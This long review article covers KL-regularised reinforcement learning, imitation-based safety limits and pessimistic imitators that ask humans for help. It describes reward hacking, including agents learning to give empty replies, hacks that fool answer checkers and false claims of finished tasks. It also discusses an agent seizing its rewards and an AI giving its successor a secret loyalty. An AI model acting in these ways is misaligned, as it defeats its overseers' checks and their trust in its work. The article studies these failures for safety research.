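The agent could adjust Mixtral's probabilities for each token of the teacher's lines. Its design kept the total divergence within the budget, and it could choose how much of the remainder to use on the next token. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, raising the budget slowly from zero during the first half of training. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently optimised because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore cover only the six agents that optimised well, and the seventh might have stayed closer to ordinary teaching.

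The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. They used much of their budget on the first few messages to establish a pattern in which teacher and student exchanged empty lines, and continuing the pattern used very little more. They also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The agents with 10 nats moved toward the same behavior, but their budget was too small to reach it fully. They used nearly all of it on becoming silent, succeeded only some of the time, and kept the double spacing.

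Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the lower divergence per token might be expected to bring behaviour closer to Mixtral's. A longer episode leaves more time after the switch, when staying silent adds almost no divergence.

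They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, judge which transcript in each pair showed better teaching. The table shows how often it preferred the transcript from the less optimised teacher, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
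| Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, but even a weak judge can recognize that a teacher who ignores a student is doing badly.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in such conversations would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, but they did not measure the human rate. If they are right, the 10-nat agents were further from human teachers than from Mixtral, as Proposition 1 allows. Web text also contains badly copied transcripts with missing lines, so Mixtral may have learned to send empty messages from damaged documents as well as from teachers who said nothing.

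The experiment supports two parts of the theory. A base model gave silence, a simple and inhuman behaviour, enough probability for an agent to exploit, and the agent exploited it. The experiment did not test the claim that nearly optimal behaviour is simple *because* it is optimal. Silence was probably close to optimal under this reward, but it would have been just as simple under a reward that punished it.

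The conversation was also a familiar kind of situation, since many documents show teachers talking to students, so the experiment could not show that novelty makes a base model easier to exploit. A more likely reason silence was so easy to produce is that language models tend to continue any pattern that has begun to repeat, which Ivgi and colleagues and Pipis and colleagues studied in other settings. In one respect this makes the result more worrying, because an agent could exploit the same tendency in everyday work without waiting for a new situation.

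### Overoptimisation

The silent teacher is an example of *overoptimisation*, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality designers care about falls. The standard study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023). According to Cohen and colleagues, the study used one reward function as the "real" one and a simpler one as a proxy that agreed closely with it on the base policy's usual behaviour. It then optimised the proxy and tracked the real reward as the KL divergence grew. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) adds that the study fitted its curves against the square root of the divergence, for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

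The real reward rose at first and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve. If the curve were exactly quadratic in the square root of the divergence and peaked at 10 nats, all the improvement would be gone by 40 nats. Moderate optimisation can therefore be useful, but it is difficult to know when to stop. Cohen and colleagues offer their theory as one explanation for the fall, since it predicts that strange behaviours with a high proxy reward lie within a moderate divergence of the base model.

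Later work on best-of-n sampling found the same tension. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, there is a "hacking threshold", an amount of selection beyond which the true reward starts to fall. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites two results that explain why this decline doesn't show up in the proxy score. The chosen response beats an ordinary one on the proxy with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for n = 1,000. But the shortfall in true reward can grow in proportion to the reward model's typical error times the square root of n, so going from 10 samples to 1,000 could make it about ten times larger.

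Strengthening the KL penalty may not help, because any penalty strong enough to block harmful changes may also block useful ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four small grid games. For each game, the researchers trained a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited the flawed reward, and an ideal policy that pursued the true reward. They then searched for a penalty weight that would rank the ideal policy above the other two. With one kind of policy, such a weight existed in all ten training runs of one game and in no runs of the other three. With another kind, it existed in 40% and 50% of the runs in two games and in no runs of the other two.

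Language models can show a similar conflict. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), models learned to satisfy instructions that a program could check, but the general quality of their answers got worse. With a KL penalty strong enough to restore the original quality, the score on the trained skill rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

### Training on checkable rewards

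In much current training, a program checks the model's answer and assigns the reward, for example by comparing the answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checks are imperfect, so a model can earn the reward with a *hack*, a wrong answer that the program accepts.

In theory, a KL penalty makes this kind of training predictable. If r(a) is the reward for response a and λ is the penalty per nat, the best possible policy is

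π(a) ∝ β(a) e^(r(a)/λ).

When the reward is either 0 or 1, every accepted response gets the same boost. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore describes ideal training as a filter. Such training makes accepted responses more common but leaves the proportions among them unchanged, so hacks make up the same share of accepted responses as they did in the base model.

Training can make a rare hack very common even when it preserves the proportions between hacks and honest solutions. Suppose a base model hacks a programming test in 0.1% of its responses and solves the task honestly in 20%. With λ = 0.1, the boost is a factor of 22,026, and the trained model hacks about 0.5% of the time. On a much harder task, the model might find an honest solution only once in a million responses, with the same 0.1% rate of hacks. The trained model would then hack about 96% of the time. Hacking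 therefore increases more on tasks where honest success is rare, which are the tasks where designers are most likely to want a more capable agent.

There is decent evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly draws on what the base model already contains. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics. On 120 competition problems, training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models ranked different tokens as most likely. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

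The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain by itself. As with the silent teacher, a few early choices changed what followed. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which base models caught up with their trained versions when both got many attempts at each problem.

Training did more than make the base model's most likely responses even likelier. When Zhang and colleagues sharpened the base model's probabilities without using the trained model, accuracy improved on easier problems but not consistently on the competition problems. The useful tokens were ones the base model ranked second or lower. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how far a much larger model can move from its starting point with longer training.

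Real training also departs from the ideal filter because all situations share the same network. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny Transformer that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 problems, the checking program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some versions it accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and in others it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64.

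About 13% of the base model's accepted answers were hacks. After training without a KL penalty, this share fell to 2.5% when each hack worked on a single problem, and rose to 16% on average when one hack worked on every problem. The network becomes more likely to give a wrong answer with each problem that accepts it and less likely with each that rejects it. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the difference between the two cases disappeared.

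The 16% is an average over ten widely varying runs, and the median run ended slightly below the base model's share. But with a larger learning rate, all ten runs amplified the universal hack, by about 60 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may explain why some earlier studies found that models only inherit hacks from their base models, while others found that training amplifies them.

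If the same holds for larger models, training should suppress misbehaviour that earns reward in only a few situations and amplify tricks that work nearly everywhere, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Training contains no examples of an unprecedented situation that could make a bad action there less likely, so the model's behaviour would depend on what it had learned from other situations.

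### What a KL bound guarantees about hacking

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) derives a limit on how much training with a KL penalty can change the probability of hacking. The result applies to idealised training that starts at the reference model and never lowers the total of reward minus penalty. If the reference model passes the check with probability p₀, the reward can rise by at most 1 − p₀, so the divergence K can't exceed (1 − p₀)/λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. A general inequality from information theory then implies that the probability of hacking changes by at most √(K/2).

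This guarantee is useful only for very small divergences. At 0.02 nats, the probability of hacking can rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so it rules nothing out. If the reference passes 20% of the time and λ is 0.1, the guarantee allows up to 8 nats. To keep K below 0.02, designers would need a λ of 40. The best possible policy would then pass the check 20.4% of the time instead of 20%, so the model would be safe from new hacking mainly because it had learned almost nothing.

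The inequality gives only a loose bound for very rare actions, and the exact formula for a given KL limit gives a tighter one. With a limit of 0.02 nats, an action with a base probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 0.3%. But K is an average over prompts, so it can be low even when the divergence on an unusual prompt is large.

Moya and colleagues also stress that the penalty limits the size of a change, not its direction. If training has made a model more honest than its reference, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference's errors. They prove more generally that no method using only the record of training can guarantee to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers too, because that record is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong.

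In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the program that graded its answers checked only the last two digits, and a hint in the prompt supplied a wrong answer that would pass. The researchers first trained the model on equal shares of correct answers and these hacks. After reinforcement learning, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. An ideal filter would have kept the two kinds of accepted answer in their original proportions. Because hacks were common from the start, the experiment shows how training can favour one rewarded behaviour over another, but not how it finds a rare one. When training also used the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

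### How widely developers still use KL penalties

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL regularisation towards a purely predictive model, but this may no longer be true. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent RLVR work has generally removed the KL penalty so that models can move further from their starting point. It cites the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and the Kimi team as one that kept the penalty for stability. These examples come from published work and don't measure how common each choice is. They also provide little evidence about companies that don't publish their methods.

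Developers who drop the penalty usually do so because it slows learning. *LORE* (2025), which describes a model for judging search results, left it out to avoid restricting exploration too much. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), removing it barely affected performance, but the researchers kept it in their final model.

Other training methods keep a KL term but measure the divergence from a model other than the base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a common training method collapsed without such a term when rewards were rare. The term in that method compares the model with a recent copy of itself, which prevents sudden changes but not slow drift away from the base model. Ackermann and colleagues tested a related method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In theory, the best policy after i replacements is the same as if the original penalty had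 been divided by i.

The KL penalty can still help when the reward is easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Without the penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to get high scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and invented formatting, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. When a simple rule checked the answers instead, the penalty barely changed this model's accuracy (72.4% with it and 72.9% without) and lowered a smaller model's from 52.1% to 44.2%. A different method, which steers training away from parameters where small changes would sharply alter the reward, did better than the KL penalty in all four cases.

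Even without a penalty, the base model limits which actions training can reinforce, because a model usually has to produce an action before it can be rewarded. In a million training samples, an action with a probability of 1 in 22,026 should appear about 45 times, but one with a probability of one in a billion has only a 0.1% chance of appearing. This limit is absent from Theorem 1, whose agent can search every possible policy. The limit weakens as training makes related actions more common, and it may not hold for an agent that can work out a strategy by reasoning before trying it.

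## Where human likelihood and human approval come apart

If a base model predicted people perfectly, an agent could no longer exploit errors in the model's predictions. But the model's probabilities would still measure only how often people would take each action, not whether anyone would accept that action from an AI system.

### Rare harms at scale

People do some harm through tiredness, haste or malice. Suppose administrators wipe the wrong server once in 10 million decisions. Someone who makes 50 such decisions a day, 250 days a year, makes 500,000 in a 40-year career, so about 19 in 20 administrators never do it. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion decisions a day, a model that imitated administrators perfectly would wipe the wrong server about 100 times a day, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so up to 10,000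 times.

The total harm doesn't rise if the system only replaces administrators who would have made the same decisions, but it does if automation makes such decisions so cheap that companies make many more of them. The harm can also become harder to repair if one misleading software update leads many copies of an agent to wipe their servers within the same hour. Designers are supposed to remember and penalise the mistakes people often make, but most designers would never have seen this mistake.

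### Speed, reach and missing checks

Many people think it is fine to say they love a gift they dislike, so a model that imitates people well would often do the same. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude not to tell even white lies like this. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. It also asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because nudging so many people toward them could affect society much more than one person promoting theirs would.

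People also trust professionals to use their own judgment partly because someone can hold them to account. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude with a professional because Claude has no licence to lose and no liability for a bad decision. This objection would apply even to an AI system that made the same choices as a good doctor. Some checks remain, since a developer can withdraw a model or face a lawsuit.

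A more serious problem arises when one system fills many positions. Askell and Carlsmith note that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could do this work instead. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 officials to comply, and each would independently do so with a probability of 99%. All of them would comply only about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent that filled all 1,000 positions and always complied would diverge from the officials by about 0.01 nats per position, or 10 nats in total. A likelihood filter would allow each of its actions, because nearly every official would do the same.

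### Choices people regret

A prediction of what people would do in a new situation describes their first attempt. Suppose researchers let 1,000 engineers choose the values of a future AI system in a realistic simulation, and 600 quietly add a preference for their own employer. A month later, 400 of the 600 regret it. A model could predict the 60% exactly, but an agent that relied on this number would have no information about the regret. If a slightly different briefing would have reduced the 600 to 200, it is also unclear which number describes what engineers "would do".

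Regret seems more likely when people have had little time to learn from experience. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi expects human intuition to be less trustworthy in more and more situations, and worries that conventional ethics is fitted too closely to past circumstances. Askell and Carlsmith expect parts of their own thinking to look misguided, perhaps deeply wrong, in retrospect. They plan to keep revising their document, but engineers may find it harder to correct an AI system that has already helped train its successor.

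### Asking for exceptional ability

Designers usually want better work than an average person would produce. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers what happens when they ask a model of human text for such work. If the prompt introduces the writer as a good person with a certain task, the model describes roughly what such a person would do. Its output is very unlikely to describe a takeover, and just as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.

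Adding "extremely capable" to the prompt should produce better work, but it also makes some bad outcomes more likely. The model might simulate a biologist whose brilliant invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Sampling many plans and keeping the best one selects even more strongly for capability. The simulated author of that plan might be a biologist more gifted than any now alive, a real biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

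A model that predicted people perfectly would exclude the deceptive AI but not the reckless biologist. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is reckless, and half of the reckless plans score in the top 0.1% because skipping precautions saves time. Then about 5% of those top plans are reckless, 500 times the share among all plans.

The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. One reader replied that the fair comparison is with systems that have no human base distribution. Quantilizers should be safer than those if the training data are safe and the task needs only mild selection. This is a reasonable defence of quantilizers, but it doesn't cover tasks far beyond ordinary human ability.

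Another reader suggested asking only for fairly good research and feeding the results back into training, so that the model's idea of "fairly good" gradually improves. The post's author thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly, but not very reassuring, because many small improvements could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system.

### A result few people expected

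People can also welcome something that no human was likely to produce. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, written by one of its internal models, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This exponent, ω, describes how quickly the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the method taught in schools, which has an exponent of about 3, takes a trillion operations. An exponent of 9/4 means a billion, and 2 means 100 million.

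Human researchers had reduced the upper bound on ω to about 2.3713. The only known lower bound was 2, because the product matrix alone has n² entries. Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers frequently conjectured that ω was 2, so an accurate imitator of these researchers would have leaned towards the wrong value.

OpenAI released a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4 on 2 October, and the proof that no method can do better on 24 November. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains how the November proof works. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. Such an algorithm could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the algorithm can't exist.

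Mathematicians took up the October result quickly. According to Maier, Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and other researchers extended the result to more general number systems. Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, appeared by the end of the month.

A person can welcome a result and also have other reactions to it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings" about an earlier set of OpenAI results. Yuen cared deeply about the questions the results answered, and had spent a couple of years in graduate school on one of them.

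A limit based on human likelihood could easily have prevented the 9/4 proof. If the proof depends on twenty ideas, and the base model gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent needs a KL budget of 138 nats to write it. The silent teacher needed no more than 20 nats. A KL budget that allows a simple bad behaviour can therefore still be much too small for elaborate good work.

The ideal predictor in Theorem 1 might give the proof a higher probability, because a short program can try every possible proof until a checker accepts one. But the theorem gives the same advantage to a search for the best way to achieve a harmful goal.

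### What the defenders can say

Cohen and colleagues accept that a KL limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a superhuman system. They aim for somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe, rather than the best performance possible. The trusted humans only have to avoid particular disasters, so nobody has to write down a theory of what is good, and white lies and unoriginal research are tolerable.

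The protection is also strong if the base model imitates humans perfectly. If humans never do X, the model gives X a probability of zero, and an agent with any finite KL divergence from the model never does X either. Some other measures of distance lack this property, including *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A cap of 0.1 on this distance would let an agent seize control of its rewards in 10% of episodes even if humans never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a cap, the best-scoring policy makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the reward, which is the wrong result when optimal behaviour is dangerous.

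This defence works for a disaster that requires at least one action humans never take, but not for the illegal order, where every action is normal and only the combination is catastrophic.

LessWrong readers of the paper disagreed about how valuable this kind of safety is. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves, and that designers then need a more direct definition of good and bad. The reader who had argued that normal behaviour can be extrapolated about as well as reward also said that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. The reader who had given the malaria example agreed that people don't want unlimited extrapolation, but saw plenty of room for AI systems to achieve normal goals in abnormal ways.

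The 9/4 proof supports this last view, because mathematicians had wanted to know ω for decades but were surprised by the route to the answer. But a normal goal doesn't make every method acceptable, since an agent could fund malaria research with stolen money.

Another reader suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a short summary of the whole episode. After its first few messages, the silent teacher looked normal token by token, but "the teacher ignores everything the student says" is a strange summary. The reader hadn't tested the idea and wasn't sure that strange summaries would always get low probabilities. A summary can also leave out the decisive detail. For example, "the engineer updated the training code" sounds normal even if the update contained a secret loyalty.

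### Judging actions by approval

Designers could instead build an *approval-directed* agent, which estimates how highly a human judge would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The judge can reject a common white lie or approve a chess move that no human would have found. Because the judge rates actions rather than entire futures, they need the agent's relevant knowledge but don't have to work out every possible consequence.

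The judges have to rate how bad a mistake would be as well as which action is best. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the judges know whether it will. If they always give the best action 1 point and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If they instead give a detour 0.9 points, a safe crossing 1 and a collapse −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes the detour.

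An agent that searches for high ratings can also find actions that judges rate highly by mistake, such as a harmful plan with a persuasive description. In an unprecedented situation, there are no earlier ratings of similar actions, so a model that predicts approval has to guess, much as a base model does. Asking real people would avoid the guess, but judging a billion decisions a day, at one minute each, would take about two million full-time judges.

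The judges also need some way to evaluate actions they don't understand. For the 9/4 proof, OpenAI put the exponent into the proof-checking language Lean, so nobody had to follow all 111 pages to trust it. People still had to decide whether the formal statement meant what they wanted it to mean. Maier found the statement short and readable, but noticed that it doesn't allow division, while the paper's main theorem does. Volker Strassen had shown in 1973 that this makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields. OpenAI had less success with unformalised work, and in October it withdrew three algebraic geometry papers because of a sign error.

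A correct proof can also prove more than the people who release it realise. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 9/4 paper also settled an old question about Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) by showing that the work needed to check a list for repeated items grows faster than the length of the list. Nobody at OpenAI noticed this, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication.

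That oversight was harmless, but a similar one could be disastrous when an AI agent designs its successor. Nobody has a short formal statement that means "this system will follow its developers' specification in every situation", so no program can check it. Judges would have to rely on code, training data and test results, much of which other AI systems may have produced. If they can't tell whether the agent has given its successor a secret loyalty, their approval does little to prevent it.

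## Ways to keep an agent safe where its base model is guessing

A base model has to divide all of its probability among the possible texts, even when its data don't show what a human would do. Some of that probability comes from ignorance, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that leaves this part unassigned and asks a human to choose the action instead.

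### The pessimistic imitator

The imitator starts from a Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted list of models of the human. At each step it ranks the models by posterior weight, from w₁ down, and keeps the nth model in its *top set* if

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

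ρ(a | h) = min ν(a | h), taken over the models ν in the top set.

When the top models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human.

Suppose three models have posterior weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is 0.15. Model 2 is in the top set because 0.2 is more than 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, but model 3 is not because 0.1 is less than 0.15 × 1 = 0.15.

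| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (weight 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Model 2 (weight 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Model 3 (weight 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Bayesian mixture | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.10 | never |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

An agent can take action C with certainty at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the mixture, but it cannot take C under any finite KL budget if the reference is the pessimistic imitator. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. At α = 0.05 it keeps all three models and asks 80% of the time, while at α = 0.25 it keeps only model 1 and never asks.

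In the earlier toy case, H described an administrator who is always careful, and H′ described one who starts doing X after an event E. When E first happened, the mixture gave X a probability of about 0.1%. The pessimistic imitator gives X a probability of zero as long as H is in its top set. If α is small enough that H′ is also in the set, no action has positive probability under both models when E first happens, so the imitator is certain to ask.

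The imitator also updates its weights only on actions that the human chose. If the agent did X once in the toy case, the mixture would then assign a high probability to the administrator having changed, but the imitator's weights would stay the same.

### Why a KL limit becomes reliable

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference for a KL limit, and the proof that it works takes one line. Let τ be the human policy and π the agent. If τ is in the top set, the minimum can't be higher than τ's own probability, so ρ(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action. Therefore

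KL(π‖ρ) − KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln[τ(a)/ρ(a)] ≥ 0,

because none of the logarithms is negative. An agent that stays within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the humans. The same holds for a whole episode, since the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An ordinary base model offers no such assurance, because it can overestimate exactly the actions that the agent prefers.

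The proof works only if the true human policy is on the list and stays in the top set. If its prior weight is w(τ) and α is less than δ × w(τ), it stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is because the expected value of one divided by the true policy's posterior weight never rises when the human supplies the data. By a standard inequality, the chance that this quantity ever reaches 1/α is then at most α/w(τ), which is less than δ. As long as it stays below 1/α, the true policy's posterior weight is above α, which is always enough for the top set.

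If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million and the designers want 99% reliability, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. In practice nobody knows that weight, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general guidance on estimating it. They also concede that a list of computer models will rarely contain an exact description of a person. They think a close approximation might be enough, but they have not proved it.

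Even if every condition holds, the limit is only as strict as a KL limit to the humans themselves. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent could still take an action about 76% of the time even if humans would take it with a probability of only one in a million. The protection is complete only for actions that humans never take. A practical version built from neural networks would lack even this protection, because a softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero.

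The agent also needs the option of not acting. In the example above, the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, so an agent that always acts diverges from it by at least −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, per decision. It would use up a budget of 20 nats within about 56 such decisions, even if it did nothing unusual. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent leave a decision open, preferably for a human to make.

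### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless. Let θₜ be the probability that it asks at step t, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w(τ) + 12),

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over all future time. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to approach zero. The number of requests can still be infinite. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop entirely.

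The bound is very large. In a toy experiment, the human is a travel agent who chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, such as whether it has a Michelin star. The imitator has 531,441 models of her tastes and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator asked her for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations it had to make, and no client left in any of 20 runs. So the imitator can ask for help far less often than the bound allows, at least when its list of models is short and includes the correct one.

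Under a related theorem, events that are very unlikely when the human acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. The theorem assumes that the world and the human respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. It contains the same enormous constant, so in the travel example it gives no useful limit on the probability of an event that the human would cause once in a million times, or even once in 10¹⁰⁰. It is useful mainly for events that are practically impossible under human control.

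### The person who answers

An imitator that asks for help needs people to answer it. If a system made a billion decisions a day and asked about 4% of them, answering would take about 83,000 people working full time, at one minute per request. The requests would also tend to arrive together, because an unfamiliar event can affect thousands of copies of an agent at once. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, recommends that agents take a safe action, such as doing nothing, until help arrives. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy an agent for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do it anyway.

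When an AI system is designing its successor, there is no clear answer to what a human would do in its position, and so nothing definite for the imitator to predict. If the system asks for help, a person on call either approves a change to the training code or doesn't, and the trusted policy is then whatever the people on call choose. This helps only if they understand what they are choosing, because the imitator will learn from their approval even when they have missed a hidden loyalty.

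Pessimism also makes good ideas harder to reach. The proof with twenty ideas took 138 nats when the base model gave each idea a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the model in the top set with the lowest estimates gives each idea a probability of 1 in 100,000, the agent needs 230 nats for the same proof.

### Ensembles and their shared blind spots

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently for a realistic list of models. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained on this principle. The obvious approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important explanations of the data.

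Suppose each of five networks misses a certain danger in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all five miss it in one case out of 100,000. But if something in their shared training data makes them all miss it in the same 5% of cases, adding more networks trained on that data won't bring the rate below 5%. Base models trained on the same web text share its stories about AI and its gaps, including the lack of any record of humans in an AI's position.

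Plaut describes an example from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor, and compared several ways of deciding when it should. Asking for help when the networks in an ensemble disagreed worked no better than asking at random. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), an earlier study of the same game, had found that the agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. If every network in the ensemble ignores the coin, moving it will not make them disagree.

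One of the two best methods in the later experiment was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. Agents that missed the coin stayed in the level longer, so they eventually asked. The method worked only because reaching the wall did no harm. An agent that seizes control of its rewards or corrupts its successor may do damage before it asks.

Networks in an ensemble can also favour the same action but assign different probabilities to its wordings. Suppose one network gives "archive the logs" a probability of 0.9 and "back up the logs" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The lower probability for each text is 0.1, and these add up to only 0.2, so the imitator requests help 80% of the time. Small differences also accumulate over a long response. If the networks leave just 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, a 100-token response has a 63% chance of triggering at least one request.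 A pessimistic language model would therefore need to compare actions rather than wording, which requires some way to recognise when different texts carry out the same action.

### Robots and agents that ask or fall back

Robotics researchers have built systems that compare outcomes in this way. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) let a robot's policy propose ten possible movements. A learned simulator predicts what each would do. A model that handles both images and text describes the results and estimates which description fits the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. If only one description is plausible, the robot acts. If several options are plausible, it asks the user what they meant, and if only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to guide its arm.

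The researchers decided which options counted as plausible using *conformal prediction*, which sets the threshold from labelled examples. With 80 examples, they chose a threshold meant to keep the right answer among the plausible options at least 85% of the time. On two tasks with a real robot, people had to intervene in about 6% and 5% of steps. With a method based on ensemble disagreement, people had to intervene in 16% and 26% of steps, partly because that method reacts to variation in the movements even when every movement would succeed. The comparison slightly favours the new method because the researchers counted a whole spoken question as one step.

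The 85% guarantee applies only to new tasks that resemble the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover an unprecedented situation. It would also be hard to extend to disasters, because conformal prediction needs at least about 1/ε labelled examples to guarantee an error rate of ε. Limiting errors to one in a million would take about a million labelled tasks.

Another option is to fall back on a cautious policy that designers already trust. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that tracks the harm an agent has done so far. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches a fixed limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 10 and the harm so far is 6, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 3 but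 not one with an estimate of 5. The estimate rises where the algorithm's model of the world is uncertain, so unfamiliar actions are more likely to trigger the cautious policy.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the method keeps expected harm within the limit with high probability, and it worked in simulations and on a real robot. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. An AI system designing its successor has a fairly safe fallback, which is to leave the code unchanged. The method also needs a measure of harm, which is harder to provide because nobody can yet quantify the risk that a line of training code creates a secret loyalty.

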